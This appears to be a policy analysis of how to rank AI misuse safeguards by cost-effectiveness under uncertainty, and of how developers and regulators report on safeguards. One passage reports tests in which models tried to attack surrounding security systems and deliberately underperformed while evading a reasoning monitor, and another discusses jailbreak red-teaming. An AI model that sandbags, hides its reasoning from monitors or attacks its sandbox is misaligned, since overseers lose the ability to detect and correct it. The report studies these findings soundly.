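| | Yearly cost | Many novices: units removed | Per £1 million | A few determined groups: units removed | Per £1 million |
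|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better classifier | £10 million | 50 | 5 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Identity checks | £4 million | 10 | 2.5 | 8 | 2 |

If p is the weight the developer puts on the novice case, the two safeguards tie when

5p + 0.4(1 − p) = 2.5p + 2(1 − p),

which gives p = 39%. Above that the classifier ranks first, and below it the identity checks do. This is a rank reversal, and no amount of testing the classifier would settle it, because the disagreement is about who the attackers are.

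The base risk also no longer cancels when there are two threats. The table assumes that removing a unit from either threat prevents the same amount of harm. If determined groups would do more damage than novices, the novice case needs a larger weight for the classifier to rank higher.

| Harm per unit from determined groups, compared with novices | Weight on novices at which the order flips |
|---|---|
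| Half as much | 24% |
| The same | 39% |
| 3 times as much | 66% |
| 10 times as much | 86% |

Errors in cost estimates can also change the ranking. At equal weights, the classifier removes 27 units on average for £10 million, and the identity checks remove 9 for £4 million. If the classifier cost £12 million, the two would tie at 2.25 units per £1 million. Software projects often overrun by more than 20%, which would be enough here to put the identity checks first.

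*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) reports a reversal of this kind in a worked engineering case about checking X-ray images of welds. An inspector could look at every image, software could classify them all, or the software could pass an image to the inspector only when it reported a serious defect. For sound welds, the mixed method was cheapest, at an expected £44 per image against £350 for the inspector. For cracked welds, it cost £3,441 against £1,350, because the software sometimes classified a cracked weld as sound and a failed weld is expensive. The mixed method is better overall only if at least about 84.5% of welds are sound, assuming that the three kinds of defect are equally common. An engineer can estimate that share by inspecting a sample of welds, but an AI developer has no random sample of future attackers from which to make a similar estimate.

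### Rules for choosing without agreed probabilities

Decision theorists call it deep uncertainty when people can't agree on the right model of a threat or on the probabilities to put into it. They have proposed several rules for choosing in this situation, and the rules give different rankings of the two safeguards.

| | Average per £1 million, equal weights | Worst case per £1 million | Largest regret per £1 million |
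|---|---|---|---|
| Better classifier | **2.7** | 0.4 | **1.6** |
| Identity checks | 2.25 | **2** | 2.5 |

The bold figure is the one each rule prefers.

Averaging the two cases with equal weights assumes they are equally likely, and the result depends on how the analyst divides up the cases. If she split the determined groups into criminals and terrorists, with the same figures for each, the weight on novices would fall from 50% to 33%. The identity checks would then rank first, although nobody had learned anything new about the threat.

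**Guarding against the worst case** means choosing the safeguard whose worst result is best. The rule needs no probabilities, which makes it attractive when nobody trusts them. But it depends only on each safeguard's worst result, so a developer using it would still choose the identity checks even if the classifier removed 5,000 units per million against novices. It suits a developer who thinks the unfavourable case is likely, or who must be able to promise some protection whatever happens.

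Regret is the gap between what a safeguard achieves and what the best available one would have achieved in the same case. The classifier's largest regret is 1.6, when the attackers are determined groups, and the identity checks' largest is 2.5, when they are novices. **Minimising the largest regret** therefore favours the classifier. This rule accounts for the size of a missed opportunity, but its answer can depend on options that the developer would never choose. If the developer also considers closer investigation of suspicious accounts, which would remove 1 unit per million against novices and 4 against determined groups, the classifier's largest regret rises to 3.6. The identity checks' largest regret stays at 2.5, and that of the investigations is 4. Adding the third option therefore switches the rule's choice from the classifier to the identity checks.

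None of these rules can replace a judgement about who the attackers are. Experts can more easily say whether novices deserve more or less than 39% of the weight than give an exact weight, and their answers show whether their disagreement affects the decision. If one expert says 60% and another says 90%, both estimates support building the classifier.

### Safeguards already in place and units of harm

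Overlap with installed safeguards can also reverse the order. If improved refusal training already removes 40 of the 50 units the classifier would remove, the classifier adds only 10, or 1 per million, and the identity checks rank first even against novices. A ranking that compares every option with today's system is accurate for the first purchase but less accurate for later ones.

*Designing an optimal HIV programme for South Africa* (Chiu, Johnson and colleagues, 2017) compared a conventional league table of 16 HIV programmes with a stepwise method, which adds the most cost-effective programme, recalculates the benefit of the others, and repeats. The order changed little. Condoms and male circumcision came first both ways, and treatment under the current guidelines stayed near the top. But a mass media campaign fell from third in the league table to seventh in the stepwise order, because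 the programmes added before it had already prevented many of the same infections. The cost per year of life saved was on average 437% higher with the stepwise method. A league table of safeguards could likewise get the order roughly right and still make the later purchases look about five times more cost-effective than they are.

The ranking can also depend on how harm is measured. Suppose one safeguard cuts the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people by 0.01 percentage points, and another at the same cost cuts the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million by 0.001 points. The first is ten times better at reducing the chance of a catastrophe, but the second is ten times better at reducing expected deaths, avoiding 100 a year against 10. Comparing a biological safeguard with a cyber one can also require putting a monetary value on avoiding a death. If the biological safeguard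 avoids 10 deaths a year and the cyber safeguard avoids £15 million of damage a year, the biological one is worth more only if avoiding a death is worth over £1.5 million.

### Scores that look like quantities

Many organisations rate each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and severity instead of estimating probabilities. They multiply the two ratings, or look them up in a coloured grid called a risk matrix. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. When rarer events tend to be more severe, a matrix can do worse than choosing at random.

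Catastrophic risks are rare and severe. Suppose a likelihood rating of 1 means a yearly chance of about 1 in 100,000, each step up the scale is a tenfold increase, and the top severity rating covers anything above 10,000 deaths.

| | Yearly chance | Deaths | Ratings | Score | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 1 in 100 | 500 | 4 × 3 | 12 | 5 |
| Risk B | 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 2 × 5 | 10 | 100 |

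Risk A scores higher, although Risk B has 20 times the expected deaths. The ratings only give an order, and multiplying them treats the steps between ratings as equal. The cyber jailbreak severity scales add such ratings, which makes the same assumption, so dividing a drop in severity score by a safeguard's cost would be a poor guide to spending.

Ranking safeguards by the wrong quantity can give a poor ranking even when the estimates are accurate. Cox (2012), in *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, simulated organisations with fixed budgets. Those that spent according to the size of each risk (probability times impact) sometimes achieved only 60% of the possible risk reduction. Those that ranked options by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98 to 100%, except with the smallest budgets, which covered very few options. This is good evidence for dividing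 by cost, but the simulated options did not interact, and an AI developer that can afford only two or three safeguards is close to the small-budget exception.

### The optimiser's curse

Choosing the safeguard with the highest estimate tends to overstate its value, even if every estimate is unbiased, because estimates that are too high by chance are more likely to rank first. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, calculated that when three options have equal true value, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error on average.

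The problem shrinks when some options really are better than others, but more slowly than the paper reported before Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulation. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected shortfall is 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22, and the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time.

The bias also grows with the number of options. Suppose a developer considers a dozen safeguards that would each remove 10 units of risk, and its estimates are typically off by 4 units in either direction. The three with the highest estimates would appear to remove about 44 units in total but would really remove 30. If the developer used 44 as its safety margin, it would be about a third short, even though nobody had made a mistake in any single estimate.

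Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior belief about how much such options usually achieve. If both are normally distributed,

adjusted estimate = prior average + w × (estimate − prior average),

where w = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance). A noisy estimate has a small w, so it moves most of the way back to the prior average.

Suppose safeguards remove 10 units of risk on average, with a standard deviation of 5. A new monitoring tool has an estimated benefit of 20 units with a standard error of 10, and a well-tested classifier has an estimated benefit of 16 with a standard error of 3. Adjusting each estimate toward the average, and more strongly when its standard error is larger, gives 12 for the monitoring tool and about 14.4 for the classifier, so the classifier now ranks higher. The adjusted ranking depends on the strength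 of the evidence as well as the estimated benefit, which seems right because the newest safeguards have usually had the least testing.

One reader of the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that it wasn't obvious which prior to use. This objection applies to AI safeguards because nobody has a record of how much past ones achieved, and the choice of prior can change the ranking. If the benefits of safeguards vary with a standard deviation of 20 instead of 5, the adjusted figures are 18 and about 15.9, and the monitoring tool ranks first again. The security controls that researchers have measured could supply a rough prior, and even a rough one is probably better than using the top estimate without adjustment.

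### Reporting how sure the ranking is

Health economists show how uncertain a ranking is with a cost-effectiveness acceptability curve. They simulate the costs and benefits thousands of times and count how often a treatment is worth its price. *Using and interpreting cost-effectiveness acceptability curves* explains that the curve plots this probability against the most the payer would spend on a unit of health, because the payer seldom states that amount. A developer could plot the same curve for a safeguard, using the most it would spend to remove a unit of risk, which is just as unsettled.

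In the running example, suppose that a unit is worth £1 million, including any disproportion factor, that the two cases are equally likely, and that the developer can build only one safeguard. The table shows the value of the units removed minus the cost.

| | Many novices | A few determined groups | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better classifier | £40 million | −£6 million | £17 million |
| Identity checks | £6 million | £4 million | £5 million |

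An acceptability curve would give each safeguard a 50% chance of being the better choice, because each has the higher net benefit in one case. The curve would not show that the classifier's net benefit is £34 million higher in one case and only £10 million lower in the other. So a developer should report the average net benefit alongside the probability.

The curve also leaves out a programme's size and any aversion to risk, as Sendi, Matter-Walstra and Schwenkglenks (2021) discuss in *Handling Uncertainty in Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*. A £1 million safeguard and a £100 million one with costs and benefits in the same proportions would have identical curves. To account for risk aversion, Sendi and colleagues tried dividing the average net benefit by the typical shortfall below it, and applied this to an expensive breast cancer drug. When they measured each treatment's shortfall against its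 own average, the drug never came out ahead. When they measured both against the older treatment's average, the drug came out ahead above 363,000 Swiss francs per year of healthy life. A third definition lowered that threshold to 209,600. A developer that wants a "risk-averse" ranking would therefore have to specify which shortfall it wants to avoid, and that choice could decide the result.

### Searching for plans that hold up

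Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, postpones assigning probabilities to plausible futures. The analyst first tests a plan in hundreds or thousands of these futures to find the conditions in which it does badly. She then looks for a change that protects the plan in those conditions and shows the decision maker what that change costs.

To test the classifier, the analyst would vary the weight on novices, the harm that determined groups could do and the cost of the system together. She would find that the classifier does badly mainly when determined groups account for most of the harm. She could hedge against this by building a cheaper classifier for £6 million and spending the other £4 million on identity checks. Suppose this combination would remove 36 units against novices and 10 against determined groups.

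| Plan costing £10 million | Many novices | A few determined groups | Average, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better classifier | 50 | 4 | 27 |
| Cheaper classifier and identity checks | 36 | 10 | 23 |

The hedge removes 4 fewer units of risk on average, but it removes at least 10 whatever the threat. A board can reasonably debate whether that is a good trade, but not the exact probability that the next attacker is a novice.

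The method's results depend on which futures analysts list. If nobody includes a stolen copy of the model, both plans will look robust even though neither would help against the theft. Analysts can also bring probabilities back in without noticing when they choose ranges, since a range of 10% to 90% gives a different picture from one of 40% to 60%. Still, the approach fits AI safeguards fairly well, because it draws attention to the conditions that would change the decision.

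### What it is worth to find out more

Before choosing, a developer can pay for more evidence. Value-of-information analysis estimates a study's worth from how often it would change the decision and how much the change would save. Without more evidence, the developer in the example would build the classifier, for an average net benefit of £17 million. If it knew which case was true, it would choose the classifier against novices and the identity checks against determined groups, for an average of £22 million. Certainty is therefore worth £5 million, which is the most any study of the question can be worth.

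Real studies are worth much less. Suppose a study of banned accounts points to one of two threats and is right a certain share of the time.

| How often the study is right | What it is worth |
|---|---|
| 70% | nothing |
| 80% | £0.6 million |
| 90% | £2.8 million |
| Always | £5 million |

The 70% study is worthless because the developer would build the classifier regardless of the result. With a unit worth £1 million, the identity checks are the better choice only if the weight on novices falls below about 23%, and this study could lower it only to 30%. Another thousand hours of red-teaming might be worth nothing for the same reason, even though it would make the estimate of the classifier's attack success rate more precise.

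Evidence is usually most valuable when the options are close in cost-effectiveness. *Cost-effectiveness of a hypothetical cell or gene therapy cure for sickle cell disease* estimates the value of perfect information at $224,100 per patient at the price where the old and new treatments are equally likely to be more cost-effective. The value is $88,900 at the study's standard price.

Di Francesco and colleagues applied the method to the weld software. Knowing its error rate perfectly would be worth at most £5,107 for 100 images of a serious defect called lack of penetration, and nothing for sound welds, where better knowledge would not change the choice. The software had classified all 60 test images of that defect correctly. But 60 successes can't rule out a rare miss, and a miss could lead to a failure costing nearly £100,000 on average, so the inspector was still the better choice in their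 analysis. They conclude that testing should go where it is most likely to affect the decision, which may not be where the uncertainty is greatest. They treat the risk as ALARP once more testing would cost more than it is worth, which is a looser standard than gross disproportion.

Value-of-information analysis requires the analyst to put probabilities on the cases that people disagree about, and it can't estimate the value of a study that would reveal a threat nobody had listed. It is most useful for turning down research that couldn't change the decision.

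### Choosing a set of safeguards

Working down a league table can also waste a budget. *Rationing in an era of multiple tight constraints* points out that this is a greedy algorithm for the knapsack problem, where the goal is to pack a bag of limited size with as much value as possible. Greedy packing works well with many small items but can fail with a few large ones. *Incorporating Portfolio Uncertainty in Decision Rules for Healthcare Resource Allocation* notes that the method assumes a buyer can purchase any fraction of a programme and gets the same return from each extra pound.

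Suppose the developer has £10 million and puts a weight of 30% on novices. The identity checks rank first, at 2.15 units per million against 1.78 for the classifier, so the developer builds them and has £6 million left, too little to build the classifier as well. The checks remove 8.6 units, but the classifier alone would have removed 17.8. Comparing whole sets of safeguards that fit the budget avoids this mistake. Five candidates make only 32 sets, and the developer can compare them all in a spreadsheet if it has an estimate of how much the safeguards in each set remove together.

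Without those estimates, a developer can swap safeguards one at a time. *Rationing in an era of multiple tight constraints* describes a rule from the health economists Birch and Gafni, under which a health service adopts a new treatment only if it can name current ones whose removal would free enough money for the new one and lose less health than the new one adds. Similarly, a safety team with a fixed number of engineers can ask which existing safeguard to stop maintaining in order to build a new one. If nobody can name one, the new safeguard needs a larger budget.

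### Are there published rankings?

A limited search of research papers found no published comparison of AI safeguards by cost-effectiveness, though one may exist. The uplift model by Clymer and colleagues comes closest, but it omits the safeguards' costs. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) instead compares two ways a company could get computing power for safety research, taking it from work on new capabilities or from customers, and measures both by the services that customers lose.

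The lack is not surprising, given the state of the evidence on benefits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) notes that technical safeguards vary in effectiveness and in how well they have been proven in the real world. It attributes part of the uncertainty to a shortage of shared measures of how safeguards perform over time. Even in health, where such measures exist, league tables that rank interventions by cost-effectiveness are contentious. *Can cost-effectiveness results be combined into a coherent league table?* (Wilson, Davies et al., 2019) reports doubts about their value, mainly because the underlying studies use different methods. Figures from two AI companies would be even harder to combine if the companies tested their classifiers against different attackers, with different traffic and different graders.

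Developers should find it easier to publish a safeguard's costs than its benefits, because they know roughly how much a classifier adds to their computing bill, how many engineers maintain it and how many ordinary requests it blocks. If developers published those figures, along with attack success rates measured with and without the safeguard, outsiders could at least work out how large the remaining unknowns would have to be for a different safeguard to be more cost-effective.

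## What developers, evaluators and regulators claim for a safeguard in practice

Developers release models without the figures that ranking methods need. They usually publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic also publishes risk reports that cover several models at once. In their 2026 documents, both OpenAI and Anthropic state their overall conclusions about risk in words.

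### Verdicts in words

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the policy for its most capable models, bars the release of a sufficiently dangerous model until its risks are "sufficiently minimized". In September 2026, after advice from an internal safety group, OpenAI's leaders decided that the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra were good enough for a public launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes those safeguards at length without giving a probability of severe harm, an estimate of the risk the safeguards remove or each layer's share of that reduction.

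Anthropic rates risk in words. It rated Claude Opus 4.6's overall sabotage risk "very low but not negligible". For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concluded in May that catastrophic risks "remain low given our current mitigations". That wording implies that the safeguards reduce risk, but a reader can't tell whether the risk would be moderate or enormous without them. If "low" could mean any yearly chance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, a safeguard that halves the risk removes 100 times more risk at the top of that range than at the bottom.

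Some risk judgements only compare one model with another. In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than its Mythos 5 model, and gave it the same protections as Opus 4.8. A comparison like this is easier to defend than an absolute estimate, but any mistake in the earlier judgement carries over. Reviewers at MCNAIR have urged Anthropic to commission independent risk assessments and to develop new tests with third parties.

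Outside reviewers don't always accept developers' conclusions. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an Anthropic report arguing that the catastrophic risk from models automating research and development was very low. Even with access to unpublished material, METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

### Scores for single layers

The Astra card has plenty of numbers about individual safeguards and about the system as a whole.

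| Test | What was running | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses automated jailbreaks seeking severe biological help | Model alone | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Responds safely to severe biology requests | Model alone | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Answers harmless biology requests | Model alone | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| Refuses harmful biology requests (SecureBio's test) | Model with safeguards | 66.2% | 82.9% |
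| Answers harmless requests (SecureBio's test) | Model with safeguards | 99% | 95.3% |

The top row shows the largest gain but is the least useful for estimating risk. OpenAI had attacker models write prompts designed to beat its earlier models, so a low score for GPT-5.6 Sol was expected. The tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, are closer to what a customer would encounter. The share of harmful requests that got through there fell from 33.8% to 17.1%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 4.7%. The two systems differ in several ways, so the results don't show which safeguard produced the gain.

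OpenAI says it trained the model's refusals separately from the classifiers to "decorrelate" them. This is a sensible defence against common-cause failure, but OpenAI doesn't report how often an attack that gets past one also gets past the other.

The red-team results also depend on who was searching. Four private organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, although they could see which stage of the system had blocked them. OpenAI's automated search also had access to the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, and it found new jailbreaks, which OpenAI then addressed. One part of that search used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, and aims to make them require "considerable time and effort" from an attacker. An uplift model would need that effort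 in hours or dollars, which OpenAI doesn't give.

The most concrete claim about harm that a model causes on its own concerns a real incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. The claim is about harm avoided, but it covers only one incident, and the testers already knew its details.

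OpenAI also tempted its models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of tests and Astra in none. In other tests, OpenAI told the models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, while a monitor read their reasoning. Astra got past the monitor in at least 89% of cases, whereas the monitor caught Sol nearly every time. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that chose to do this. So alignment improved from Sol to Astra while one of the checks on the model got worse, and the card has no common unit for combining the two changes.

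### Eleven months without a classifier

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report revealed a failure that tests of a classifier would not detect. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's biological classifiers did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access and produced some 133 million exchanges.

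rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report, links this gap to a worse rating for known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Neither rating went above "low".

A single word can't show how much the gap mattered. Suppose Anthropic had published an estimate that the classifiers remove half of the added biological risk. An outsider could then have asked what share of would-be attackers might have been among the 50,000. If the answer was 2%, the classifiers' benefit would have fallen by 2% for those eleven months. If vetting had kept nearly all attackers out, the loss would have been close to zero. Either estimate would be rough, but people could dispute it.

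### What evaluators and regulators ask for

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025) sets out a five-step procedure.

1. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, including which attackers and which harms they cover.
2. It describes the safeguards it plans to use.
3. It collects and documents evidence that they are sufficient, such as red-team results, and notes the weaknesses of that evidence.
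4. It plans how to reassess the safeguards after release, including what would trigger a new assessment.
5. It justifies whether the evidence and the plan together meet the requirements from the first step.

The procedure makes it easier to check a claim that safeguards are sufficient, because a reader can compare the evidence with a requirement that the developer wrote down beforehand. But it doesn't require the developer to say how much risk the safeguards remove. A requirement such as "a novice needs at least 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak" would satisfy the first step, but someone would still have to estimate how much harm the 100 hours would prevent.

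Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models. They may express each estimate as a number, a range or a rating such as "moderate". They must also set limits on acceptable risk with a safety margin, and explain to the EU's AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable and what would invalidate that explanation.

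Under the Code, companies must also test the mitigations themselves. The more a company relies on a mitigation to call a risk acceptable, the more thoroughly it must test that mitigation, including under deliberate attack. It must also consider whether the mitigation might become less effective. But a company can meet these duties with ratings in words, without estimating how much each safeguard contributes. A regulator can therefore use the Code to question a weak classifier, but has little basis for judging whether a different safeguard would have been a better use of the money.

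*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the published safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance.

| Area | Median score | Score from combining the best practice of every company |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification, including models of how harm would occur | 16% | 47% |
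| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The lowest combined score is for risk analysis, the area closest to estimating what a safeguard achieves, so a company can't fix its weakness in this area by copying its competitors. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many of their limits rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable".

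The grades measure written commitments, which may be better or worse than what a company does in practice. Some of the graders had also helped write the framework that the benchmark comes from. The low scores for risk tolerance are still informative, because a company would normally have to set a numerical limit before measuring its risk against it.

### Bounding instead of estimating

When developers can't estimate a risk, they often try to bound it by choosing pessimistic values for the uncertain inputs and showing that the risk still stays under a limit. Stelling and colleagues recommend a version of this in which a company pairs a threshold for a model's abilities with one for its safeguards. If the model's abilities reach the first, its safeguards must reach the second, and the company should use a risk model to explain why that keeps the remaining risk tolerable.

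OpenAI estimated an upper bound on Astra's ability in its biology tests. Astra correctly answered 63% of a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge but refused many questions. OpenAI counted every refusal or partial answer as a success, which raised the score to 90%, above the experts' 80%. Scores on three of the four tests for this level of danger passed OpenAI's thresholds, so it kept its stronger safeguards. If Astra's true ability was closer to 63%, OpenAI would have erred on the side of caution.

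The method works well for deciding whether a model needs safeguards, or whether the remaining risk is tolerable. It works badly for working out what a safeguard is worth. The risk a safeguard removes is

risk removed = threat without the safeguard × share of it that the safeguard stops.

A cautious analyst overstates the threat and understates the share of it that the safeguard stops. Both choices raise the estimate of remaining risk, as intended, but they push the estimate of risk removed in opposite directions and cancel only by coincidence. Suppose the best estimates are a threat of 100 expected deaths a year and a safeguard that stops 80% of it, and the developer will tolerate up to 250 deaths.

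| Inputs | Threat | Share stopped | Deaths remaining | Deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimates | 100 | 80% | 20 | 80 |
| Pessimistic about the safeguard | 100 | 40% | 60 | 40 |
| Pessimistic about the threat | 400 | 80% | 80 | 320 |
| Pessimistic about both | 400 | 40% | 240 | 160 |

The bound of 240 is under the limit, which is what the developer needs to show, but the calculation doubles the safeguard's apparent benefit. If the analyst had assumed a threat of 150 instead of 400, the same method would have given 60 deaths avoided and understated the benefit by a quarter. A reader who sees only the bound can't tell whether the benefit is overstated or understated.

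The two kinds of pessimism also distort different decisions. Overstating a threat doesn't change how the safeguards against it rank, but it makes them all look too valuable relative to their costs and to safeguards against other threats.

Using pessimistic estimates can change how safeguards rank even against the same threat, because the best-tested safeguard needs the smallest allowance for uncertainty. Suppose a classifier stops 500 of 1,000 test attacks, and monitoring catches 10 of 20 planted accounts. Both succeed half the time, but an analyst who takes the bottom of each 95% interval would credit the classifier with 47% and monitoring with 30%. At equal cost, the classifier would then look over 50% more cost-effective, only because it is cheaper to test and so was tested more.

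Meeting a limit doesn't show that a risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A developer that shows only that its estimate of 240 is below a limit of 250 hasn't compared the cost of reducing the risk further with the benefit. It could use the same model to check the limit and make that comparison, by reporting a cautious figure for the remaining risk and a best estimate, with a range, of the risk each safeguard removes.

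### Should developers publish numbers?

People who favour numbers argue that even rough ones make judgement more disciplined. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company with no stated risk tolerance still has one, implicit in its choice of safeguards, where outsiders can't examine it. A stated figure also makes it obvious when a company relaxes its standards. When Anthropic changed its description of a risk from "very low" to "low", readers could tell that the risk had gone up, but not whether it had doubled or risen a hundredfold.

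Critics object that a figure such as 0.3% looks like a measurement even though experts' estimates differ by a factor of 200. Koessler and colleagues and SaferAI both advise against basing decisions on such figures alone.

An analyst can also adjust the inputs to get a preferred result. The earlier safeguard avoids 10 expected deaths a year, and the developer must accept costs of up to £200 million for it, so at £50 million the developer has to adopt it. But if an analyst who would rather not build it halves the number of attacks, the chance of success and the deaths per success, the benefit falls to 1.25 deaths a year and the limit to £25 million, so the developer may refuse. Each change is smaller than the factor of 3 by which HSE expects some inputs to be uncertain, so none of them would look dishonest.

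This objection is serious if only the total is published, but weaker if the inputs are published too, because an outsider could then restore the three values and see the answer reverse. Verbal ratings are just as easy to tune, and nobody can rerun the calculation behind a rating of "low".

Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for leaning on tests at deployment. They argue that these cases rely on the reputation of a method that British nuclear regulators adopted in 1965, but leave out much of what made it work. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and testing is one step among many. Feakins and colleagues also found a case that gave evidence for a claim about cyberattacks but no argument connecting the two. They warn of "paper safety", in which a document merely confirms a decision already taken.

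Adding a probability to such a document wouldn't fix it, but the engineers' remedy would help with estimates too. A developer that recorded the reason for each safeguard and the hazard it addresses, from the start of training, would know what each one was supposed to prevent and could check later whether it did.

OpenAI publishes only a summary of its internal Safeguards Report because the full version contains information that could help attackers. It also keeps its detailed biological attack scenarios private, though it has shown them to selected outside experts. Withholding scenarios and jailbreak methods seems right, but withholding an estimate of the total risk removed is harder to defend, because an attacker learns little from the claim that all the safeguards together remove between half and nine tenths of the added risk. A breakdown by layer is more sensitive, since it could show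 attackers where to concentrate, but OpenAI already publishes refusal scores for the model without its filters.

The law may also encourage developers to be vague. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework. A regulator can more easily test a promise to keep risk below 1 in 10,000 a year than a promise to keep it "acceptable". Regulators could reduce this incentive by requiring every large developer to report estimates in the same form, and by penalising companies for hiding the inputs to their estimates but not for revising the estimates when new evidence arrives.
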